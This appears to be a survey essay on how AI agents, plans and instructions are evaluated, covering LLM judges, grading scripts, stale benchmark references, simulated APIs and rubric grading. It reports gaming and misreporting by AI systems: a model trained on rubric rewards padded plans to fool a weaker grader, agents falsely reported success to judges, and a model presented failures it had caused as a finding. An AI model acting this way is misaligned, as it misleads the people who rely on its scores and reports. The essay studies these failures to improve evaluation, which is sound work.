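A judge can give an agent credit even when the record shows that the agent did nothing useful. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 233 tasks, in 9,218 runs. A judge scored the more open-ended tasks from a summary of the run, the files it produced and a rubric. In early tests, the judge gave positive scores to some runs with empty outputs or missing files.

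They therefore wrote rules to pick out suspicious scores and had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, compare each one with the full record. It found 143 scores that the evidence didn't support, and the researchers reset them to zero. Of these, 86 were for runs stuck in "deadlock loops". Another 20 carry the label "pseudo-tool-call credulity", which suggests that the judge mistook text resembling a tool call for a completed action. All 106 cases came from models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, with a limited memory for text.

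The 143 cases don't give an error rate because the rules selected which scores to review, automatic checks had scored many of the other runs, and the audit didn't look for successful runs that the judge had marked too low. Liu and colleagues conclude that judges often mistake plausible reasoning for completed work. The judge made these mistakes even though it could inspect the files, while a judge of written instructions has only the plausible text.

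### Execution checks that reject good runs

Studies of verifiers need correct labels to compare against, and these often come from scripts that inspect the computer after a run. Although these scripts check an actual run, they can be wrong too.

In February 2026, Cui and colleagues audited the grading scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Two annotators reviewed every run that the scripts had passed and found no false passes. When they reviewed the runs that the scripts had failed, one annotator found 37 successes and the other found 35, with 34 in common.

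The size of the problem is clearer as a share. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attempted 361 tasks, and the scripts passed 55.9% of its runs, or about 202. That leaves about 159 failures. If the 34 shared cases were really successes, the scripts were wrong about 21% of the failures, and the agent's true success rate was

$$\frac{202 + 34}{361} \approx 65\%$$

Cui and colleagues describe three of these tasks:

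- The agent had to change the language of the Chrome browser to Korean. It did so with typed commands instead of through the menus, and the script rejected the result.
- It had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few names, such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
- It had to add a column to a table that already had columns A and B. It put the new one in column D, and the script checked only column C.

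In each case, the script could read the computer's state correctly, but its author had written down a smaller set of acceptable final states, $G$, than the request implied. The column example is the most debatable, since many people would expect the new column to go next to the others.

These errors also make verifiers look worse than they are. The verifier that Cui and colleagues built agreed with the scripts on 83.1% of Claude's runs and with the corrected labels on 92.9%. The researchers had a stake in the higher figure, but they kept the script's verdict whenever the two annotators disagreed. VeriCUA's 79.5% accuracy on desktop programs may also be too low, because its labels came from the benchmark's own scripts.

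### When there are only written steps

Each method supplies something that the judge of the Zoom instructions lacked, and each needs something that written instructions don't provide.

| Method | What the evaluator gains | What has to exist first | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline step matching | The screen before each step | One recorded run | Other routes, and recovery from mistakes |
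| Graph of screens | Several acceptable routes | Many recorded runs | Unrecorded routes, and anything the app doesn't display |
| Judging screenshots | What one attempt showed on screen | A finished attempt | Changes that never appeared on screen |
| Inspecting the machine | Saved files, settings and stored data | A finished attempt and access to the machine | Whether the steps work from another starting state |

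To use the last two methods on written help, an evaluator would have to have a person or an agent try the instructions. Zhang and colleagues ran something close to this test. The detailed version of their instructions describes, step by step, a route that a person had verified in the real app, while the short version gives only the goal. People and software prepared these instructions for the benchmark, so it tests the agents, not a model's ability to write help.

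Surprisingly, the detailed steps did not raise the agents' success rate. Averaged over the eleven models, agents succeeded in 34% of runs with detailed steps and 35% with only the goal. The steps did keep them closer to the expected route, as about 23% of their actions were wrong turns, compared with 28% when they had only the goal. Each agent had a limit of 15 actions, and people might follow the same steps much more successfully.

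These instructions described a working route, yet about two-thirds of the attempts to follow them failed. If an evaluator had used these agents to test the instructions, most of the failures would have been false fails. A fair test of model-written software help therefore needs a control in which the same agents follow steps that a person has verified in the same app. If the agents also fail with the verified steps, their failures are weak evidence about the model's instructions.

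Successes would be easier to interpret, but only for the phones in the trial. A run on Ana's phone can't show what will happen on Ben's, so the evaluator would have to repeat the trial with different app versions and account types. The instructions could help by stating which ones they cover. Ben would learn why he can't blur his background himself from a line such as "If the menu has no background option, ask your administrator."

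## Tasks that depend on services, products and laws that change

Ben couldn't follow the Zoom instructions because his account differed from Ana's. They could also stop working for Ana if she used them again a year later and Zoom had moved the menu. A correct procedure can become wrong when a company closes a service that a step relies on, a redesign removes a button, or a government changes a fee or a waiting period.

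### The date and the person asking

Suppose a city's 2024 instructions for getting a parking permit are to fill in a form, attach proof of address and post both with a cheque for £40. In 2026 the city raises the fee to £55. In both years, anyone who drives a company car also needs a letter from their employer, a requirement missing from the instructions.

| | In 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resident with their own car | Works | Fails: the fee is too low |
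| Resident with a company car | Fails: no letter | Fails: no letter, and the fee is too low |

Only the date changes along a row, and only the person changes down a column. In the state-and-goal model, the new fee changes what posting the form does ($\gamma$), while the company car is part of the starting state ($s_0$). A date on the instructions would warn readers that the fee may have changed, but it wouldn't help the driver of the company car, who needs a line such as "for cars registered in your own name".

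Researchers who test agents on live websites run into outdated reference answers and sites they cannot open. In 13 of 100 public tasks that *WebFovea* (2026) examines, the reference answer no longer matched the website or used a different definition. Sixteen sites were unreachable from the testers' network, although people elsewhere may have been able to open them. *Back to Basics* (2026) leaves out 20 of 300 tasks because nine websites blocked the testers' network. Bot checks became more common as more requests came from one address, so the testing itself affected access.

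### How an old reference reverses a verdict

SelfAware, a question set released in 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that by 2025 the correct answer was India. A judge that trusts the old reference will mark "India" wrong and "China" right.

The same thing could happen to the judges in *How2Everything* and *StepBench* if, for example, a new law gave co-owners 60 days instead of 30 to respond to an apartment sale.

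Jiang and colleagues measured how many answers had gone out of date in five sets of factual questions. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, then used a search system to find the current answers. As of July 19, 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions differed from the ones the system found, depending on the set. The 64% figure is hard to believe, because it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and would mean that nearly two-thirds of the answers had reversed. The search system was also only about 90% accurate in a manual check, so the true rates may be lower.

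Old references cause false fails and false passes, which can partly cancel out in a total score. Let $y$ be the stored answer, $y^*$ the current one and $\hat{y}$ the model's. Jiang and colleagues subtract the model's score against the stored answers from its score against current ones. Cases where $y$ and $y^*$ agree drop out of the subtraction, which leaves

$$P(\hat{y}=y^*) - P(\hat{y}=y) = P(\hat{y}=y^*\neq y) - P(\hat{y}=y\neq y^*)$$

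The first term on the right is the rate of false fails, and the second is the rate of false passes. The difference was positive, meaning false fails were more common, for 70% of the combinations of model and question set. False fails occurred on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the combination. GPT-4o mini, which often gave up-to-date answers, had some of the highest rates. An old reference can therefore distort a ranking by penalising a model more when its answers are more up to date.

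### What happened to ToolBench

Some benchmarks can stop working because they depend on live services. *ToolLLM* (2023) introduced ToolBench, which tests whether models can complete tasks by calling APIs. These are services that a program contacts over the internet, for example to look up the weather or track a parcel. ToolBench covers 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) checked in *StableToolBench* which APIs still worked. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each API and sorted the replies by keyword. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Another 6.4% failed because the testers weren't authorised, which depends on who makes the call, and the remaining 49.2% counted as unavailable.

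The 49.2% figure overstates how far the services had decayed. Of the 8,095 APIs in that group, 4,247 failed because ToolBench had processed its own copies of the documentation incorrectly, and Guo and colleagues fixed those errors. The other 3,848, about 23% of all the APIs, couldn't be reached or found, had changed their inputs, or failed for some other reason. Some of these failures may have been temporary, because the keywords for an unreachable service included "rate limit" and "timed out".

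Agents' scores had fallen too. ToolLLaMA, a model trained for ToolBench, had a reported pass rate of 57% on one group of tasks, but only 34% when Guo and colleagues repeated the test. They found that switching off working services lowered scores, so services that stopped working probably explain part of the fall.

The scoring was also unstable. ToolBench's judge, GPT-3.5, passed any task that it labelled unsolvable, whatever the agent had done. In one pair of runs on the same 200 tasks, the judge labelled 23 tasks unsolvable when the agent used one method and 68 when it used another. The second method had the higher pass rate, 50.5% against 33%, even though the judge marked fewer of its answers as solved. Guo and colleagues therefore drew up a fixed list of 765 solvable tasks, out of 1,100, and replaced the judge with GPT-4 Turbo.

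These figures are out of date, but researchers still use the collection. *ToolOmni* (2026) describes ToolBench's full set of 16,464 APIs as a realistic test of open-ended tool use.

### Replacing the services with simulated ones

To keep the benchmark usable, Guo and colleagues put a virtual server between the agent and the APIs. It handles each call in up to three stages:

1. It looks for a saved reply to exactly the same call.
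2. If it finds none, it tries the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply from the API's documentation and up to five saved examples of real calls.

The server then saves the new reply for next time, even if GPT-4 Turbo made it up. By February 2024 it held about 165,000 replies. These covered roughly 97% of the calls in new runs by four agents whose earlier calls were already stored there, and 76% to 91% of the calls by agents built on newer models.

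This made the scores much more stable. When the researchers switched off half of the working tools, one GPT-4 agent's score went from 69.7% to 69.9%. The benchmark can therefore produce stable scores even when it loses services, but those scores can still differ from what the agent would get with the real services.

Guo and colleagues' two main tests of the simulator measure whether its replies are plausible. In one, three people compared real and simulated replies from 70 APIs and more often chose the simulated ones as looking more like real replies. In the other, a person checked 50 simulated replies against the documentation and found 90% of them reasonable. The researchers considered plausibility sufficient, giving the example of a weather service that only needs to return a reasonable temperature, not the real one.

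That may be enough for testing whether an agent can call a weather service, but not for checking whether someone should take an umbrella. The simulator is also instructed to leave the error field empty, so agents get little practice handling failed calls.

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later compared simulated replies with real ones, using 158 new tasks whose APIs still worked. The same agents ran with the real services, with GPT-4o as the simulator, and with MirrorAPI, a small simulator model trained on real calls and replies. Agents scored much lower with GPT-4o than with the real services, but their scores with MirrorAPI were close to the real ones. A simulator can therefore give the wrong success rate even when its replies are convincing.

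MirrorAPI was much less accurate on services it hadn't seen in training. On a 0-to-100 version of BLEU, its successful replies scored 74 to 86 for familiar APIs and 36 for unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored between 10 and 15 on both. BLEU is a crude measure, but the drop is large. The drop matters because a benchmark most needs a simulator for services that have closed, and nobody can collect new training examples from those.

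Simulators have even more trouble when an action changes stored data. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the full stored data, an action and the program code that carries it out. With extended reasoning switched off, the models were right at least 99% of the time when the action changed nothing, but they predicted the new data correctly only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. The test is strict, because one wrong field counts as a failure and some fields, such as the exact time, are unknown until the code runs.

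The worst errors are hard to notice because a simulator's reply can be right when its data is wrong. When an action changed three or more items and a model got the new data wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases. A simulated airline could confirm a booking without recording that the seat was taken, then sell the seat again. Simulators written as ordinary code can avoid this by keeping real records. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tests such simulators from the same starting state as the real tools and reports that, on two measures of wording, their replies were about three times as close to the real tools' replies as a baseline's were.

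### Services that still work but answer differently

The 2024 survey of ToolBench counted an API as working if it returned a reply without an error, but didn't check whether the reply had changed. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) checked for such changes in tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside services. They repeated the calls from 246 recorded runs and compared the new replies with the old ones.

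Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned an identical reply and 67% a different one. Only 0.4% had clearly broken, through a changed interface or missing data. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all 320 failures were permanent, the broken share would be at most 26%.

A different reply isn't necessarily a problem, since a new search result may support the same answer. But when the difference does matter, there is no warning. If a fee rises from £40 to £55, a program that only checks whether the fee page loads will miss the change.

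The rate of change also varied by subject. Replies from developer tools were identical 90% of the time, compared with 26% for law and compliance and 19% for science and health. The legal figure comes largely from one publisher's services, some of which hardly changed while others almost always did, so it is weak evidence of how often laws themselves change.

Kamiński and colleagues scored agents on the recorded replies so that a model's result wouldn't depend on the day of the test. As with offline step matching, a valid route can fail because nobody recorded it. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic score on 74% of 750 results, but on about 95% of the results it had passed. Most of the disagreements were therefore over results that the automatic score had wrongly failed, though missing recordings were only one possible cause.

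### Online-Mind2Web and its expired tasks

Another option is to stay on the live web and replace tasks as they expire. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, randomly sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection of website tasks, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths. The share that had become impossible may be lower, because a task can still be possible after its recorded route stops working.

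Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. It includes 167 of the original tasks unchanged, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a related benchmark and 75 new ones. They also promised to replace any task that expires with one of similar difficulty.

Because tasks on live sites often have no fixed correct answer, they also built WebJudge, a judge that doesn't need one. It lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with human labels on 85.7% of runs, and its estimates of agents' success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 percentage points. WebJudge avoids the problem of outdated references, but only because it judges recorded runs.

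Developers had reported success rates close to 90% for some agents on WebVoyager, an earlier live benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, the success rates of six agents ranged from 28% to 61% when people judged the results. Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's tasks were easier, and that its judge often marked tasks as successful when agents falsely reported success. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample but only 22% of an Online-Mind2Web sample. Expired tasks don't explain the gap between the benchmarks, since they would have lowered the WebVoyager scores.

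Scores from live sites are also hard to compare over time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a top score of 42.3% across 22 later evaluations on Online-Mind2Web, below the earlier 61%. The later tests used different agents, and the websites had had months to change, so the lower score doesn't show that agents had become worse. None of these 2025 scores is a good guide to current agents.

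When nobody maintains a benchmark, developers can end up testing on different versions of it, as happened with WebVoyager. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one developer dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another made tasks easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars instead of five. *Back to Basics* drops 107 of the 643 tasks, which raises one agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%.

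### Four responses

Each response to change keeps some part of the task and gives up another.

| Response | What the score measures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude tasks that name a service, product or organisation | Skill at tasks that seem stable | Many ordinary requests, and any warning about dependences without a name |
| Freeze a copy | Skill with the service as it was on one date | Later changes, and often routes that nobody recorded |
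| Simulate the service | Skill at handling plausible replies | Current facts, and some real failures and effects |
| Date and refresh the references | Skill with the service as it is now | Easy comparison with older scores |

Freezing is the best choice for a fair comparison between models, and it can also be used to study change. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web, with the same tasks and data. People refined a general plan for each training task while using only one of the designs. An agent that followed these plans then succeeded in 757 of 768 attempts across all six. The researchers had also told the agent the desired outcome, which must have helped, but the result suggests that general steps can still work after a redesign.

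An instruction such as "Turn on blur in the app's video settings" will probably stay correct longer than a list of exact taps. But it is less specific, so a judge looking for severe vagueness may fail it.

For instructions that people will use now, dated and refreshed references make the most sense, because the other methods don't test whether the instructions are still correct. Refreshing the references can be partly automated. *PersonaTrail* (2026) first replays recorded routes on the live site, which requires no language model. A task stays if at least three replays reach the right final page. Otherwise, a model that is given the target tries to find another route. This process catches broken routes but can miss changed content, such as a new fee on a page that still opens.

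Checking the content requires a source. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer so that a later reviewer can see what the site showed at the time. *EverydayBench* (2026) checks claims about current web content against the pages the agent cites rather than against a stored answer. The correct answer can then change with the website, but a judge would also have to check that the cited page is current and applies to the person asking.

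Both checks are easier if the task keeps its proper names. Suppose a benchmark builder changes "Get a parking permit in Leeds" to "Get a parking permit for your street". The new task doesn't name a city, so it may pass a filter that removes tasks with named entities, but the fee and the rules still depend on the city. A reviewer checking the £40 fee wouldn't know which council's website to open.

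## Travel and research plans: goals with many acceptable results

A parking permit in Leeds has one correct fee at a time, but a weekend away has no single correct hotel. Suppose someone wants a two-day city trip for under £400 and leaves four things open: the hotel, the museum, the restaurant and the walk. If ten options are acceptable for each, the number of acceptable itineraries is

$$10 \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 = 10{,}000$$

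A benchmark builder who stores one itinerary as the reference leaves out the other 9,999 acceptable ones. Partial credit for matching choices doesn't help much, because about 66% of the acceptable itineraries ($0.9^4$) differ from the reference on all four choices and would still score zero.

Having many acceptable results is different from having many routes to one result. Ana may be able to turn on blur before or during a Zoom meeting, but either way the result is a blurred background. In the state-and-goal model, the set of successful final states for this task, $G$, is small, and several sequences of steps lead to it. For the city trip, $G$ is large, but part of its boundary is clear because the trip must cost less than £400.

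Whether the trip is enjoyable is a matter of taste. Two people could take it and disagree afterwards, so even carrying out the plan wouldn't show whether it was good for everybody. Chang and colleagues left creative tasks out of How2Everything for much the same reason.

### Checking an itinerary without travelling

An evaluator can list the conditions that every acceptable itinerary must meet, instead of comparing each itinerary with a single reference answer. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. An agent searches a fixed database of nearly four million records, most of them flights, and writes an itinerary. GPT-4 Turbo then converts the text into a table of journeys, meals, attractions and places to stay, and a script checks the table against the database and the request.

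The script applies up to 13 constraints. Xie and colleagues call a constraint "hard" if it appears in the request and "commonsense" if a sensible planner would respect it without being told.

| Type | What the script checks |
|---|---|
| Commonsense | Every item is in the database |
| Commonsense | Nothing important is missing, such as a place to sleep |
| Commonsense | Each day's activities are in that day's city |
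| Commonsense | The route between cities is reasonable |
| Commonsense | No restaurant appears twice |
| Commonsense | No attraction appears twice |
| Commonsense | The means of transport don't conflict, such as flying and driving one's own car |
| Commonsense | Each stay is at least as long as the host's minimum |
| Hard | Total budget |
| Hard | Room rules, such as allowing pets |
| Hard | Room type |
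| Hard | Cuisine |
| Hard | Transport, such as no flights |

Suppose an itinerary puts two people in a private room for two nights. If the database lists a three-night minimum for that room, the script fails the plan, though a reader would see nothing wrong with it. The database supplies a fact about the starting state that the itinerary leaves out, much as the written rules for the kitchen showed that the fridge was closed.

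Twenty graduate students wrote one itinerary for each request, and Xie and colleagues kept only those that passed the script. These itineraries show that every request has a solution. The script doesn't compare a model's itinerary with the students' itineraries, so an entirely different trip can still pass.

### What a passing itinerary can still lack

None of the 13 constraints covers opening hours, the distance between two attractions in the same city or how tiring a day is. An itinerary could pass even if it includes a museum visit on a day the museum is closed, or lunch an hour's drive from everything else. The script also can't check whether the travellers would enjoy the trip.

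A good trip can violate some of the constraints. Many people would happily have breakfast at the same café twice, but the script counts a repeated restaurant as an error. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that they based their criteria on their own consensus.

Xie and colleagues also reset each trip's budget using the cost of the human-written itinerary, because the original budgets might have been too generous and allowed too many solutions. The tighter budgets make $G$ smaller, as rewriting the goals did in How2Everything. A model that plans a trip slightly over budget fails, although a real traveller might have paid the difference.

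Because the database is frozen, a passing itinerary might also include a restaurant that has since closed.

### Most constraints met, few acceptable trips

The original results are out of date, but they show how much partial credit affects a score. Only 0.6% of GPT-4 Turbo's itineraries met every constraint when it had to find the information itself, and 4.4% did when the researchers gave it all the information it needed.

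With that information, GPT-4 Turbo passed 80.6% of the individual commonsense checks, but only 15.2% of its itineraries passed all eight. Pass rates varied widely between constraints. The model never repeated an attraction, but it met the minimum-stay requirement in only 29% to 37% of cases, depending on the difficulty of the request. A simple program that minimised cost passed 72% of the commonsense checks, but none of its itineraries passed all eight.

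GPT-4 Turbo's scores are a poor guide to current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved formal planning tasks with very long solutions, so the best models probably no longer fail on nearly every trip. Developers can also train models on the benchmark's rules. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) turns TravelPlanner into a training environment that tracks spending and checks constraints as the agent builds a plan. A high score after such training would show that a model had learned to meet these constraints, but not that it could plan trips with different ones.

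Later benchmarks also try to cover some of what TravelPlanner leaves out. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) introduces TravelBench, which uses requests and preferences from real users. In some tasks, the agent has to ask the user about preferences the request didn't mention, and in others it has to recognise that it can't fulfil the request. Asking questions can turn some preferences into ordinary constraints. Once a traveller has said they hate museums, a judge can check whether the itinerary includes one.

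### Grading research plans with requirements from papers

No database lists the facts that decide whether a research plan will work. Carrying out every plan would be slow and expensive, and in medicine a flawed plan could harm people. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, instead graded plans with rubrics. A rubric is a list of separate requirements, each marked as met or not met. They built the rubrics from published papers in four stages:

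1. Llama 4 Maverick read a paper and wrote up to three research goals, each with 15 requirements that a good plan should meet.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 reduced each list to ten requirements and selected one goal per paper.
3. The model under test received only the goal and wrote a plan of at most 750 words.
4. A grader, which could see the rubric, looked for weaknesses in the part of the plan that dealt with each requirement. It used seven general guidelines, including whether the plan was specific, well justified and efficient.

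A requirement counted as met only if the grader found no broken guideline. The plan's score was the share of requirements it met.

One goal was to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. Some of the rubric's ten requirements repeat conditions from the goal, such as the condition that the system be fully automatic. Others come from the paper's own solution, such as the requirement that the system decide when to stop revising by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation. A plan that stopped when the models' success rate levelled off might work just as well, but a strict grader could mark that requirement as unmet. To this extent, grading with the rubric still means comparing a plan with a single reference solution.

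The score also depends heavily on detail. Llama 4 Maverick wrote a reference solution for each goal with access to both the paper and the rubric. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded these solutions, they met only 24.1% of the requirements, although they described research that people had already completed. Goel and colleagues explain that the solutions were vague and omitted important details. A good idea can therefore score low because it is poorly described.

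### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues used the rubric scores to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, by reinforcement learning. An unchanged copy of the model served as the grader. They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, and each had 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours.

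| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would probably lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less unnecessary complexity? | 36.4% |

The overall result is good evidence that training on rubrics improved the plans in the experts' opinion. It is weaker evidence that the plans would work, because nobody carried them out. The average usefulness score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, a fairly small change.

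Goel and colleagues also report that the trained model won 31 to 2 on the goals where all three experts agreed. This sounds much stronger than 70%, but it adds little. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, the expected number of unanimous decisions out of 100 would be

$$100 \times (0.7^3 + 0.3^3) \approx 34 + 3 = 37$$

The actual figures, 31 and 2, are close to these numbers. So the experts may have agreed that the trained model was usually better without agreeing much about which of its plans were better. Ties could also have reduced the number of unanimous decisions, so this is only a rough check.

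Language models agreed only weakly with the experts. The majority verdict of three models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 with the experts' consensus. Like Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues conclude that a single automatic verdict may be unreliable but that averages over many plans are still useful.

This matters for the other subjects in the study because experts judged only the machine-learning plans. Language models alone graded the plans based on medical papers and on recent preprints in eight fields, and their grades showed relative improvements of 12% to 22%.

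### Higher scores without better plans

Continued training raised the scores from the grader, Qwen3-30B, after the plans had probably stopped improving. Goel and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the plans throughout training. Both graders' scores rose until about step 120. After that, Qwen3-30B's scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which they suggest may have fooled the weaker grader. For their main results, they used the model from step 100.

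Even that version had become too complicated. One of the grader's seven guidelines was to keep cost and effort low. Qwen3-30B graded the plans as improving on this guideline, while Claude graded them as getting worse. The experts' answers on feasibility support Claude's grades.

The problem resembles the way How2Judge rewarded longer answers, but here a 750-word limit kept plans from growing. The model could still raise its score without improving the plan by fitting more experiments and specifications into the same space.

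Adding a second model as a grader helped because its weaknesses differed from those of the first grader. This approach works only when a stronger model is available, and Goel and colleagues note that developers of the strongest models would need human experts instead.

### Faults that judges of research miss

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice faults in open-ended research. The researchers used recorded runs and reports from agents that search for information and write cited answers. A language model edited one step or passage to introduce a specific fault and left the rest unchanged. Two people then checked that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original. The benchmark, REFLECT, contains 472 pairs of original and edited versions.

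Each of 14 judges scored both versions separately and passed the test if it gave the original a higher score. The highest pass rates were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in using tools and 47.5% for faults in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so a pass rate below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The low rates mean that a fault often left the judge's score unchanged or even raised it.

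Faults involving evidence were especially hard to detect. On tool use, GPT-5.4 detected 90.9% of the structural faults but only 37.0% of the faults in groundedness, which is whether the work rests on the evidence the agent found. The 90.9% is a rough figure because the published percentages imply only 11 structural pairs. But Claude Opus 4.7 also detected more of the structural faults (81.8%) than of the groundedness faults (51.9%).

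All four judges in this comparison detected more of the report faults when they judged passages instead of whole reports. With a rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. Judging the whole report worked better for some other faults, such as drifting away from the question, because each passage can be reasonable when read alone.

Wang and colleagues also tested rubrics with broad criteria, such as relevance and use of evidence, rather than requirements written for each task. On final reports, these rubrics helped every judge they tested, but on recorded steps the effects were mixed. When Qwen3-32B judged steps separately, its detection rate fell from 34.3% without a rubric to 21.4% with one. Wang and colleagues suggest that scoring several criteria over a long run can overload a weaker judge.

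REFLECT tests recorded runs and finished reports, not research plans, which are much shorter. Its detection rates may not apply to plans, but they are a reason to doubt that a high score from a judge means a plan has no serious fault.

### When good parts make a bad plan

The case for rubrics is that they replace a vague question with ones people can answer. Raters asked "Is this a good study?" may each apply a different standard. "Does the study have a comparison group?" is much easier to check, and if two raters disagree, they at least know what they disagree about. Rubrics also let raters accept very different plans. Researchers use rubrics to judge code patches for similar reasons.

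The main weakness is that a plan can meet every requirement and still fail. The count of 10,000 city trips assumed that every combination of acceptable choices was itself acceptable. Suppose three of the ten hotels and three of the ten restaurants are expensive, and the £400 budget covers an expensive hotel or an expensive restaurant but not both. Then

$$3 \times 3 \times 10 \times 10 = 900$$

of the trips are over budget. A rubric that checks only whether each choice is acceptable will pass all 900. Adding a requirement for the total cost solves this particular problem, but somebody has to think of it. Other combinations may fail because the museum is too far from the restaurant, or because the walk is too long for the afternoon.

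Research plans have similar problems. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of six models on work from the authors' own research group, Epoch AI. In a small pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models. Setting a text limit and reporting failed runs are both reasonable, but the conclusion was wrong because the limit had caused the failures. A judge reading the plan beforehand could have predicted this only by knowing how much text those models needed.

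Epoch graded the work against the standards it expects of its employees. The leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met an average of 65% of the rubric's requirements. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

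In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2's partial scores averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra's averaged 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Counting only acceptable work would have missed this difference, since both models would have scored zero.

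Partial scores are useful for comparing models or tracking progress, but someone deciding whether to use a plan needs to know whether it meets every essential requirement. An average can hide a failure on one of them. If a plan for a medical study meets nine of ten requirements but includes no way to tell whether the treatment caused the improvement, a score of 90% is misleading.

The other objection is that whoever writes the rubric decides what counts as good. When Goel and colleagues asked the experts to review the automatically written requirements, the experts rated 84% as at least necessary for a good plan, which leaves an average of 1.6 doubtful requirements in every list of ten. Reviewers can also judge listed requirements more easily than they can notice a missing one.

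### Experts, comparisons and several references

One response is to have experts write the requirements. They know which faults would ruin a study and which are minor, and they can add requirements about how the parts fit together. This is expensive, and the experts still have to choose a standard. Epoch's standard reflects what Epoch wants from its staff, and another organisation might accept work that Epoch would send back. But a written rubric lets outsiders see the standard and object to it.

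Raters can also compare two pieces of work as wholes. A rater can decide that one itinerary is better than another without listing every requirement, and can consider faults that no rubric mentions. In an OpenAI test described in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts designed realistic tasks in fields such as law and finance. Other experts and AI models did the work, and a third group of experts graded it without knowing who or what had produced it.

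Comparing two plans shows which is better, but both may be bad. One remedy is to compare every candidate with work that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this approach for real freelance projects, including architecture, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent reached this level on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released, and Claude Fable 5 later reached it on 15.8%. Using a single reference as a standard of quality is better than checking how closely a candidate matches it, because a very different design can still pass.

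Language models can make such comparisons more cheaply than people, but not always reliably. The most accurate judges that Wang and colleagues tested compared two versions directly and reasoned before answering, but this method was also among the more expensive. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because judges can favour a version because of its position. Hong found a different bias in the November test, where models preferred their own work to better work by people.

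Benchmark builders can also collect several references, though the number they need depends on how they use them. For the city trip, 20 complete itineraries would cover only 0.2% of the original 10,000 if a candidate had to match one exactly. Suppose a judge instead accepts any hotel, museum, restaurant or walk that appears in at least one reference. If the people who write the references choose independently and at random, the expected share of options covered is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, and the share of complete trips covered is about

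$$(1 - 0.9^{20})^4 \approx 0.60$$

Combining the references therefore covers about 60% of the trips, but it also lets through some of the 900 that are over budget, so a judge would still have to add up the cost of each trip, as the TravelPlanner script does. Real people would choose popular hotels and restaurants more often than obscure ones, so 20 references would probably cover less than 60%.

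## StepBench: steps that can be done in more than one order

A city trip can have thousands of acceptable results. A recipe usually has one, but a cook can often reach it by doing the steps in different orders. Take a recipe for courgette fritters:

1. Grate a courgette.
2. Chop an onion.
3. Beat two eggs.
4. Mix the courgette, onion and eggs with flour.
5. Fry spoonfuls of the mixture.
6. Drain the fritters on kitchen paper.

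Step 4 needs the results of steps 1, 2 and 3. Frying needs the mixture, and draining needs the fried fritters. Requirements like these form a partial order, which fixes the order of some steps and leaves others free to swap. If $a \prec b$ means that step $a$ must come before step $b$, the recipe has five requirements:

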